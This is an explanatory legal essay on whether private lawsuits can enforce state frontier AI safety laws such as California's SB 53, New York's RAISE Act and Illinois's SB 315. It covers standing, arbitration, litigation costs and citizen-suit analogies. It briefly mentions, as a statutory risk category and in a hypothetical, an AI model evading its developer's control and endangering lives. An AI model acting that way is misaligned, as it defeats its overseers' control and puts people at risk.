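# Can private lawsuits enforce AI safety obligations against well-resourced developers?

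## How a private lawsuit enforces a legal duty

Private enforcement is the use of civil lawsuits by people and organisations outside government to hold others to the law. In public enforcement, an attorney general or a government agency brings the case. The United States relies heavily on private enforcement. Consumers, workers, patients, shareholders and business rivals regularly sue large companies there, often through lawyers paid a share of the winnings. Some American states now impose safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, though the first of these laws leave enforcement to state officials. Whether injured users, classes of consumers, advocacy groups, competitors or employees could also enforce such duties depends on how a private suit works and what it costs to bring one against a defendant with far more money.

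A private person needs a legal basis to sue. A statute may let private people sue over a breach, which is called a private right of action, and courts occasionally infer this right when a statute doesn't state it. Otherwise the plaintiff relies on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which someone who causes an injury, such as through negligence or by selling a defective product, may have to compensate the injured person.

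Safety duties are difficult to enforce through private lawsuits mostly because they require action before anything goes wrong, while liability is for harm that has already happened. A company with a procedural safety duty, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within a set number of days, breaches it the day it fails to act, even if nobody is ever hurt. The economist Steven Shavell (2012) observed that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts applying the negligence rule look at a defendant's care only after harm occurs. He considered this an advantage of the negligence rule, since courts examine fewer cases and can examine them more closely. For procedural duties it is an obstacle, because a missing safety report leaves no particular person with a loss to claim.

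### Finding a breach and getting into court

Someone has to notice a breach before they can sue over it. The victim of a car crash knows about the crash, but a user of an AI system has no way of knowing that its developer skipped a test. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, treats this as one of the main grounds for choosing between legal tools. Liability relies on what victims know about the harm they suffer, so it works poorly where only an official investigation would uncover the conduct. Anyone can check whether a document is missing from a company's website. For other breaches, a wealthy developer starts with an advantage because it holds the records and can have its lawyers run internal reviews so that attorney-client privilege covers much of what they find.

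The defendant may then try to move the dispute out of court. An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and companies often pair it with a waiver of class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone with the same claim. Federal law requires courts to enforce most arbitration clauses, and in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) the Supreme Court enforced one with a class-action waiver even though proving a single claim would have cost more than the claim was worth. Arbitration is private and has no jury, less access to the other side's documents, and almost no appeal. But a clause in the terms of service generally binds only the people who accepted them, so it is a weaker defence against a stranger whom the product injures.

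A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to actual cases and controversies. Two modern rulings on the Fair Credit Reporting Act have made it stricter. That 1970 statute regulates companies that compile reports on consumers. It lets people claim statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving a loss, as well as punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

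The first ruling was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins*, from May 2016. Robins, a consumer, accused a website operator of violating the Act. The Court held, with two justices dissenting, that a plaintiff cannot sue in federal court over a bare procedural violation. It sent the case back because the appeals court had not considered whether the injury was concrete. But according to Justia's summary, the Court also said that violating a procedural right can be injury enough in some circumstances.

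*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) narrowed that opening. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold an alert that compared only a consumer's first and last name with a Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his name had matched. He sued for a class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, TransUnion had sent misleading reports to outside businesses for only 1,853 of them during the seven months at issue. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the nine justices, held that only the 1,853 could sue over the alerts, and summarized the rule as "No concrete harm, no standing." He compared an undisclosed file to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer.

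The Court also treated injunctions and damages differently. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a federal judge for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, but generally cannot collect damages for the risk alone. In Kavanaugh's example, a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver has no claim if the driver never hits her. Much of AI safety law concerns risks that have not yet materialised, so under this reasoning most people whom a developer merely exposes to danger cannot get damages in federal court.

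A missing safety report may be an exception. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court allowed voters to sue over information that a disclosure law entitled the public to see. The government raised this "informational injury" in *TransUnion*, but the class members there had received their information, though in the wrong format, and the law involved was not a public disclosure law. If a developer withheld a report that the law required it to make public, a plaintiff could argue that *Akins* is the closer precedent. The plaintiff would still have to explain how the report would have been useful to them, and would probably win only an order to publish it.

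Plaintiffs can also turn to state courts. State Court Report explains that Article III does not bind these courts and that most state constitutions contain no similar wording. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in dissent that TransUnion's victory might be "pyrrhic" for this reason. *Grokking the Supreme Court’s TransUnion Decision*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, noted his remark and reported that some defendants, who usually prefer federal court, had begun arguing that plaintiffs did have standing so that their cases would be heard there.

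State courts can also turn away plaintiffs who have suffered no loss, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in *Fausett v. Walgreen Co* (2025). A customer had topped up a prepaid debit card at a Walgreens drugstore and received receipts showing ten of the card's sixteen digits, where federal law permits five. The trial judge and the appeals court let her sue, reasoning that Illinois does not follow federal standing law, but the state's highest court reversed them. The law firm Vedder's *Illinois Supreme Court Places Standing Limits* describes the two tests the justices used. A plaintiff has "statutory standing" if the law specifies who may sue and under what conditions, and she meets those conditions. Any other plaintiff needs "common law standing", which requires a distinct and palpable injury. The federal statute did not specify who could claim the damages, so the customer needed such an injury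 and had none.

Uninjured people can sue under Illinois's biometric privacy statute, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the justices distinguished the federal credit reporting law because Congress had not defined who could sue under it. A state legislature that wants private enforcement of a procedural AI safety duty therefore has to specify who holds the right. That may not be enough, because the court left open whether statutory standing also requires a concrete injury (Mayer Brown, *Top Illinois Decisions of 2025*). Flaherty and Ogren's *The New Standing Doctrine, Judicial Federalism, and the Problem of Forumless Claims* uses "forumless claims" to mean valid federal claims that neither federal nor state courts will hear. It argues that the Supremacy Clause obliges state courts to hear them.

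### From the motion to dismiss to settlement

Early in the suit, the defendant usually files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no remedy even if every fact she alleged were true. Losing the motion does little harm to a rich defendant, because it can raise most of the same points later. In 2019 Walgreens made four arguments for dismissal, including that the law did not cover a cash top-up and that the customer lacked standing. The judge rejected all four that November. Walgreens raised standing again when the customer sought to represent a class, and twice more on appeal, until it won.

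Discovery usually follows, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. For a claim about AI safety, it may be the only way to see test results, incident logs and internal messages. The defendant can contest each request, claim trade secrecy, or hand over more documents than a small law firm can review. It can also ask for a protective order, which lets the plaintiff's lawyers use confidential documents in the case but not publish them. Some orders also bar them from sharing the documents with other lawyers suing the same company, so the next plaintiff has to pay to find the same evidence again.

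A plaintiff who wants to sue on behalf of a class needs a judge to certify it. In Illinois, the judge considers whether the class is too large for everyone to join individually, whether common questions outweigh individual ones, whether the representative will protect the other members, and whether a class suit is a fair and efficient way to resolve the dispute. Claims over identical receipts fit these tests well, but injury claims usually fit them badly because each person's medical history and use of the product differ. Courts handle injury claims in a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages the pretrial work for many separate suits and a few early test cases, called bellwether trials, help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

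Class certification multiplies what the defendant can lose. The Walgreens class had at least 1,596,850 members, so statutory damages could have run from about $160 million to $1.6 billion. Illinois, like the federal courts, allows a defendant to seek an appeal of certification before trial, and Walgreens did so in March 2023. The appeals court refused to hear the appeal. The state supreme court agreed to hear it, then changed its mind after the parties had filed their briefs. The appeals court then ruled for the customer, and the supreme court took the case again. It ended the class claim in November 2025, nearly six and a half years after the complaint and before a jury had heard any evidence.

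Ramirez sued in February 2012 and won class certification in 2014. After a six-day trial, a jury awarded every class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The appeals court cut the total to about $40 million. In 2021, the Supreme Court removed most of the class. At the reduced rate per person, the remaining 1,853 members would have shared about $9 million.

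Most suits settle well before this. A settlement pays the plaintiff sooner and with certainty, and it usually lets the defendant avoid admitting fault and keep the terms confidential. It can also remove an unwelcome precedent. Before the Walgreens case reached its first hearing, an Illinois appeals court ruled in a similar suit against FedEx that a customer could sue over her receipt. FedEx appealed and then settled, and in November 2019 the state supreme court ordered the appeals court to vacate its ruling.

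*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) is the classic account of why this pattern favours large organisations. It divides litigants into "one-shotters", such as an accident victim or a spouse in a divorce, and "repeat players", such as an insurer or a prosecutor, who handle many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. Repeat players write the contracts, know the specialists, and can accept occasional losses because they care about the overall result across many cases. They can also litigate to shape the law, not just for money. An injured person wants the best payment available now and will give up the chance of a good precedent to get it. A company that expects a hundred more such claims will settle the ones likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable one, until the published decisions tend to favour it.

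Galanter's best illustration came from Stewart Macaulay's study of car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it might have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its conduct for years. The dealer's lawyer, working for a share of one recovery, could not match that. Galanter called his argument speculative and warned against equating "repeat player" with "rich". He also saw some advantages for one-shotters. They have no continuing relationship to protect, so they can fight without fear of reprisal, and where claimants' lawyers share information, as they did in car accident cases, settlements gain some value as precedent. The same reasoning suggests that a law firm with hundreds of similar clients can become a repeat player too.

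### Two calculations

Two sums decide whether a private suit will change a developer's behaviour. The lawyer does one of them. Injured people can rarely pay by the hour, so they hire a lawyer for a contingency fee, a share of the recovery that is owed only if there is one. Such a lawyer will take a case on commercial terms only if

fee share × chance of winning × damages > cost of the case.

The developer does the other, and will take a precaution only if

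cost of the precaution < expected liability it avoids.

Suppose an AI product injures a woman badly enough to justify $5 million in damages, and she has a 30% chance of proving her case. If her lawyer takes 40% of any award, the expected fee is 0.4 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $0.6 million. If expert witnesses, document review and a trial cost the lawyer $2 million, nobody will bring the case. Damages would have to reach nearly $17 million for the expected fee to cover those costs.

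Now suppose that twenty people have similar injuries and their lawyers coordinate. They spend $5 million once on the common work, such as discovery and experts on how the model behaves, and $0.3 million on each client. The suit narrowly goes ahead, because the twenty cases are worth $12 million in expected fees and cost $11 million. It would still be profitable with seventeen cases but not with sixteen, which would bring in $9.6 million and cost $9.8 million. A defendant that moves four of the twenty into arbitration can thus make the other sixteen uneconomic without winning an argument about any of them. The defendant can also make the full suit uneconomic by pushing the chance of success below 27.5%, or by delaying it. If the lawyers pay the costs at the outset and money costs them 10% a year, fees that arrive three years later are worth about $9 million.

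The twenty injuries amount to $100 million of harm. If nobody sues, the developer expects no liability and has no legal reason to spend anything on preventing them. If all twenty injured people sue, it expects to pay $30 million plus its own legal bills, so it will spend up to about that much on prevention. It will still skip a $50 million precaution that would have prevented all the harm.

Shavell gives the standard correction, which is for courts to multiply damages by 1/q when injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm they cause. Here that means $16.7 million per person. A lone suit also begins to break even at that amount, but only because of the numbers chosen. The correction assumes that the 30% reflects valid claims failing for lack of evidence. If most of the failed claims were wrong about what caused the injury, multiplied damages would make the developer pay for harm it did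 not cause.

TransUnion's earlier history shows how a company can find it cheaper to risk damages than to comply. In 2005 another consumer, Sandra Cortez, sued over the same name-matching alert, which had matched her, born in 1944, with someone born in 1971. A jury awarded her $50,000 in actual and $750,000 in punitive damages and urged the company, in a note on the verdict form, to overhaul its practices. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion then made "surprisingly few changes", according to the appeals court, which Thomas quotes in his dissent in the Ramirez case. It stopped matching names that were merely similar and began calling a match "potential", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

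### When there is nothing to compensate

A lawyer working for a contingency fee has no financial reason to bring a case without damages, even one that is likely to succeed. Suppose a developer fails to publish a safety report that the law requires. The breach is easy to prove, so assume the chance of winning is 90% and the suit costs only $0.3 million. An injunction would force the developer to publish the report, but it would produce no money from which to pay the lawyer's 40% fee.

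Statutory damages are one of three common ways legislatures can make these suits worth a lawyer's time. Damages of $1,000 per user would make each user's claim worth $360 to the lawyer, so a class of 834 people would cover the cost of the suit. But after *TransUnion* and *Fausett*, those users may lack standing in any court unless a state law clearly authorizes them to sue. When a product has millions of users, total damages can also exceed any harm, which gives defendants a strong reason to fight class certification.

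Fee shifting makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. It would return $0.3 million in the 90% of cases that succeed, which averages $0.27 million across all cases, slightly less than the cost. It therefore suits near-certain claims and organisations that do not need to make a profit. With the 30% chance of success in the injury example, it would recover on average less than a third of what the lawyers spent.

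A bounty gives the plaintiff part of a penalty that would otherwise go to the state. In a qui tam suit, the best-known form, a private person sues in the government's name for a share of the money recovered. If the penalty were $10 million and the plaintiff's share 25%, the plaintiff would receive $2.5 million. The lawyer would take $1 million of that, for an expected fee of $0.9 million after allowing for the risk of losing. A bounty can also make standing easier to establish, because the suit is based on the government's injury. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning for qui tam suits in 2000.

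### Liability and regulation compared

Alternatively, officials could enforce the duty, leaving private suits to deal with injuries. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that should determine the choice: whether the regulator or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Private suits are expensive. By the estimates Shavell later cited, lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

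Some features of AI development favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use its knowledge to prevent that harm. Victims may be scattered or unable to tell what harmed them, which favours regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither is generally better than the other and that using both is usually better than using either alone.

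Shavell's point about ability to pay bears most on very large harms. A defendant is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who will treat a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. Any frontier developer could pay a $5 million injury claim, but it could well be judgment-proof for the damages from a catastrophe.

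A developer without enough assets to pay for all the harm it causes may take a precaution under negligence that it would skip under strict liability. Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would cut its probability from 5% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it avoids $4 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays however careful it was, a developer with $45 billion in assets would skip the precaution because it reduces the developer's expected loss by only 4% of $45 billion, or $1.8 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, provided that the courts accept it as proper care. The same developer would therefore spend the $2 billion to avoid a 5% chance of losing $45 billion, an expected loss of $2.25 billion. With $30 billion in assets, it would skip the precaution under either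 rule.

Insurance does not reliably close the gap. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim, and so may rationally buy less cover or none. His remedies include minimum asset requirements, liability for parties with some control over the injurer, and direct safety regulation, which does not depend on what the company could pay afterwards.

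## Frontier AI safety laws that only the state can enforce

Three American states have adopted direct safety regulation for frontier developers. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature then rewrote it to follow the California text. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

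### What developers have to do

The statutes share most of their definitions. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

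The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A chatbot's contribution to one user's death falls outside the definition.

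SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The law prescribes the topics, but the developer chooses its own commitments and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change is that violating one is now illegal.

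The developer must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

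The final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and makes large developers file a statement of ownership and pay for the state office that administers the law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and from 2028 it will require an annual audit by an independent firm with access to unredacted records. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

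### Who can sue, and for how much

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The law separately lets safety employees sue over retaliation.

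New York's attorney general may sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the next subdivision, nothing in the article may be read to create a private right of action. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same limits for a suit "brought exclusively by the Attorney General" and also disclaims any private right of action. California's SB 53 has no such disclaimer, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. But California courts infer a private right of action only where the legislature clearly intended one, and nothing in the law suggests that it did.

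These sums are small for the companies involved. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, which is roughly $1 million every 40 minutes and $3 million every two hours.

A $1 million penalty is probably enough to make a developer file an incident report, which costs almost nothing, but it does less to make a developer keep an expensive promise. For example, a framework might require a company with $13 billion in annual revenue to delay a release by a week to finish its tests. If the delay costs 1% of that week's revenue, or $2.5 million, a single $1 million penalty is cheaper. Bad publicity could change that, and so could how a court counts violations, because the statutes do not specify whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or 30.

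The state pays for the suit, and much of its evidence will come from the developers' own filings and, in Illinois, from auditors. All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but they do not create a privilege against discovery, so a private plaintiff with another valid claim could still ask the developer for its copy.

### How private enforcement was left out

California's first attempt, SB 1047, also had no private right of action. State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in 2024. It went further than SB 53 by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar "critical harms". Only the attorney general could sue over breaches of that duty, but penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill covered models that cost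 more than $100 million to train, so the cap for a first violation was always above $10 million.

In July 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked legislators to narrow the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, limiting it to a missing or unimplemented safety protocol, false statements about the protocol, and imminent catastrophic risks. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators adopted much of this in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He did not object to who would enforce it. SB 53 kept the disclosure duties and dropped the duty of care.

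New York's bill became weaker in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as first published by the New York State Senate, prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual audits, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. It also voided contract terms that waived liability for a breach or shifted it to customers. The version that passed in June 2025 replaced percentage-based penalties with fixed amounts and expressly ruled out private suits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of further changes because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law contains neither the release prohibition nor the audit requirement.

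Illinois legislators added the bill's disclaimer of private suits by amendment, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously. Only five senators voted against it.

| Bill or law | Outcome | Maximum penalty, first violation | Maximum penalty, later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% |
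| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | Amended | 5% of computing cost for all the developer's frontier models | 15% |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Signed, then replaced | $10 million | $30 million |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final | In force from January 2027 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |

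There are good reasons to leave these duties to an attorney general. Private suits over late reports would depend on statutory damages, which can add up to enormous sums. They would also put incident reports in the hands of many more people, and the California legislature found that publishing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Private suits could also make frameworks worse, because a company that expected a lawsuit over every sentence would promise as little as possible.

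The main argument against state-only enforcement is that it depends on one official's budget and priorities. In October 2026, Colorado's attorney general's office published draft rules for an AI law due to take effect the following January. In the cover letter, the office promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind the office later. Members of the public have the opposite problem, because they generally can't make an attorney general bring a case.

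The confidentiality argument for state-only enforcement is strong when applied to incident reports but weak when applied to frameworks, which are already public. A legislature could have reserved penalties for the attorney general and still let private people ask a court to order publication of a missing document.

### Using the duties in other lawsuits

SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the New York and Illinois statutes contain the same words. A private plaintiff with another claim can therefore try to use a breach of these laws to support it.

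An injured person might rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute counts as proof of carelessness. California presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the legislature wanted to prevent, and the plaintiff belongs to the group it wanted to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person trying to obey the law would have. In New York, breach of a specific statutory duty is generally negligence in itself. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

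Most breaches of SB 53 would fail the causation test because a missing transparency report does not injure anybody by itself. A claim would be more promising if the developer had violated its own safety framework. If it promised to test each model for help with biological weapons, skipped the test, and released a model that helped someone carry out an attack, the survivors could point to a specific broken commitment that the statute required the developer to keep. Late reporting might also qualify. If a developer knew that a model had escaped its control and endangered lives but waited a week to tell the authorities, someone injured on the sixth day could argue that the required 24-hour warning would have protected her. The family of a person who died after long conversations with a chatbot would have a much harder case, because legislators wrote these laws with mass casualties in mind.

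Courts also disagree about whether a plaintiff can base negligence per se on a statute that she could not enforce directly. After data breaches, customers have often based such claims on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has no private right of action. Some federal judges have allowed these claims, while others have dismissed them as a way around Congress's decision. The disclaimers in New York and Illinois strengthen the developer's side of this argument. Plaintiffs can reply that the negligence claim does not depend on the safety statute and that the statute expressly preserves it. No court has decided the question for any of the three frontier laws, or whether violating a framework that the company wrote itself counts as violating the statute.

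Even without a presumption, a plaintiff could offer the framework as ordinary evidence of what a careful developer would do. In New York, though, a company's internal rules cannot be the basis for liability where they demand more than ordinary care.

California's unfair competition law may be a better fit for breaches that injure nobody physically. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the word "unlawful" lets private plaintiffs sue over breaches of many other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers used it to sue over alleged breaches of a federal bank disclosure law after Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. The California Supreme Court let them proceed, partly because Congress had left consistent state laws in place. SB 53 likewise preserves other remedies. It also lacks the clause in the state's consumer privacy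 act that bars private claims under other laws based on a breach of that act. A developer would emphasise the word "only" in SB 53's enforcement clause, but that sentence is about civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the unfair competition law.

Since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that she lost money or property because of the breach, and she can win only restitution and an injunction. A subscriber who would not have paid $20 a month had she known that the developer was ignoring its framework might get her fees back. The injunction would matter more, since a judge could order the developer to publish a missing report or follow its framework. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the state's highest court held that a contract can't waive the right to seek an injunction that protects the public, which weakens the usual arbitration defence.

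Advocacy groups may also be able to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the same court held that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter an unfair practice, unless it is only preparing for litigation. An AI safety group that spent staff time responding to a developer's breach of its own framework could argue that it meets this test. A separate California statute lets judges award lawyers' fees to plaintiffs who enforce important public rights, so a group could afford a suit that brings in no damages. No court has ruled on an unfair competition claim based on SB 53, but such a claim is the most plausible way for someone without a physical injury to enforce the law.

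A plaintiff could also claim that a published framework was false, without proving a breach of the frontier laws. Consumer protection statutes in all three states let private people sue over deception. New York recently expanded its law to cover unfair and abusive practices, but Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* explains that private people can still sue only over deceptive ones.

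Consumers would have difficulty proving that a developer's false statement about its risk framework cost them anything, since few people read a framework before subscribing to a chatbot. Investors could prove a loss more easily. If a listed company falsely claimed to have followed its framework and its share price fell when the truth emerged, shareholders could bring a securities fraud class action for large losses. Judges tend to dismiss both kinds of claim when they rest on vague assurances, such as a commitment to responsible development. A specific promise to run a named test before each release is much easier to prove false, so the threat of these suits gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. No court has decided such a claim over a framework required by one of these laws.

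### Suing to strike down the law

A developer with enough money can also challenge the law that imposes the duty. The clearest example so far involves Colorado's SB 24-205, an anti-discrimination law rather than a frontier safety law. It required developers and users of AI systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring and lending, and only the attorney general could enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The company's complaint, posted by Law360, cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the free speech rights of online platforms and quotes Governor Jared Polis, who had expressed "reservations" when he signed the law.

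On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, suggested that the intervention could begin an effort to displace state AI laws through litigation.

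Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked for the pause because legislators might replace the law. The state could not penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned injunction request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado repealed the law on May 14, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which mainly requires notices and explanations when automated systems influence important decisions about people.

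The suit probably wasn't the only reason for the repeal, since Polis and Weiser had announced in 2024, weeks after the signing, that they wanted the law revised. But the suit protected companies from enforcement while legislators rewrote the law, and xAI did not have to win any constitutional argument. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the case was still pending and enforcement still suspended. The replacement law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and its detailed rules were still in draft when the attorney general's office held a hearing on them on October 26.

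xAI did less well in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. It sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its enactment, and the company appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Minnesota's attorney general had opposed the injunction, whereas Colorado's had agreed to a pause.

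An agreement like Colorado's can stop enforcement completely only where the attorney general is the sole enforcer. If injured people could also sue, an order against the attorney general would not ordinarily bind them, although a ruling that the law was unconstitutional would still hurt their cases. Texas deliberately used this limit on court orders in a 2021 abortion law that only private people could enforce, which left opponents with almost no official to sue in advance. The Supreme Court allowed only a narrow challenge, against state licensing officials.

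The frontier laws could also face a free speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework similarly forces it to express opinions on a controversial subject. California could answer that the developer chooses what to promise and only has to describe its safety practices accurately. A win for the developer would also prevent plaintiffs from basing negligence per se and unfair competition claims on a breach of the statute, but they could still sue for ordinary negligence.

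### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress could remove the state duties by legislation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft released in June 2026, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. It would also prohibit states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all appear to fit that description, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. General negligence and consumer protection law does not target AI development, so plaintiffs could argue that they could still bring those claims.

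Private people could enforce the new federal duties only if the statute showed that Congress intended to create a private right of action, the test federal courts have applied since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). A federal law that did not address private suits would therefore replace enforcement by state attorneys general with enforcement by federal officials alone. Congress had not enacted the proposal by early December 2026.

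## Environmental citizen suits and the Exxon Baytown case

Congress doubted that federal agencies would reliably enforce the main American pollution laws it wrote in the 1970s, so it let private people sue as well (Rea 2025). The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act each contain a citizen-suit clause, a private right of action against companies that break emission limits or permit rules. The frontier AI laws have no such clause. Pollution cases are the best American evidence of what might happen if they did, because a plaintiff in a citizen suit can win without proving that the pollution made anybody ill.

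### How a citizen suit works

A would-be plaintiff first notifies the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then usually waits 60 days. During that time, the company can comply or the government can bring its own case. If the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the company in court, the private suit cannot go ahead.

Companies sometimes try to take advantage of this bar. In 1992 the advocacy group Friends of the Earth sent a notice to Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state agency's complaint against the company and paid the filing fee. The company and the agency settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the private suit continue.

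A plaintiff who wins can obtain an injunction. The judge can also impose a penalty for each day of each violation, now up to about $124,400 a day under the Clean Air Act. The money goes to the US Treasury rather than to the plaintiffs, although a judge in a Clean Air Act case may direct up to $100,000 of it to projects that benefit public health or the environment. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely on fee shifting, which works best for violations that are easy to prove.

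### Who can sue, and over which violations

*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) set the modern standing test, which requires a plaintiff's injury to be personal and either past or imminent. Two members of the wildlife group said they hoped to return "some day" to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American-funded projects threatened endangered animals. The Supreme Court held that, without travel plans, they faced no imminent injury. It added that Congress cannot let anyone sue based only on the public's general interest in seeing the law obeyed.

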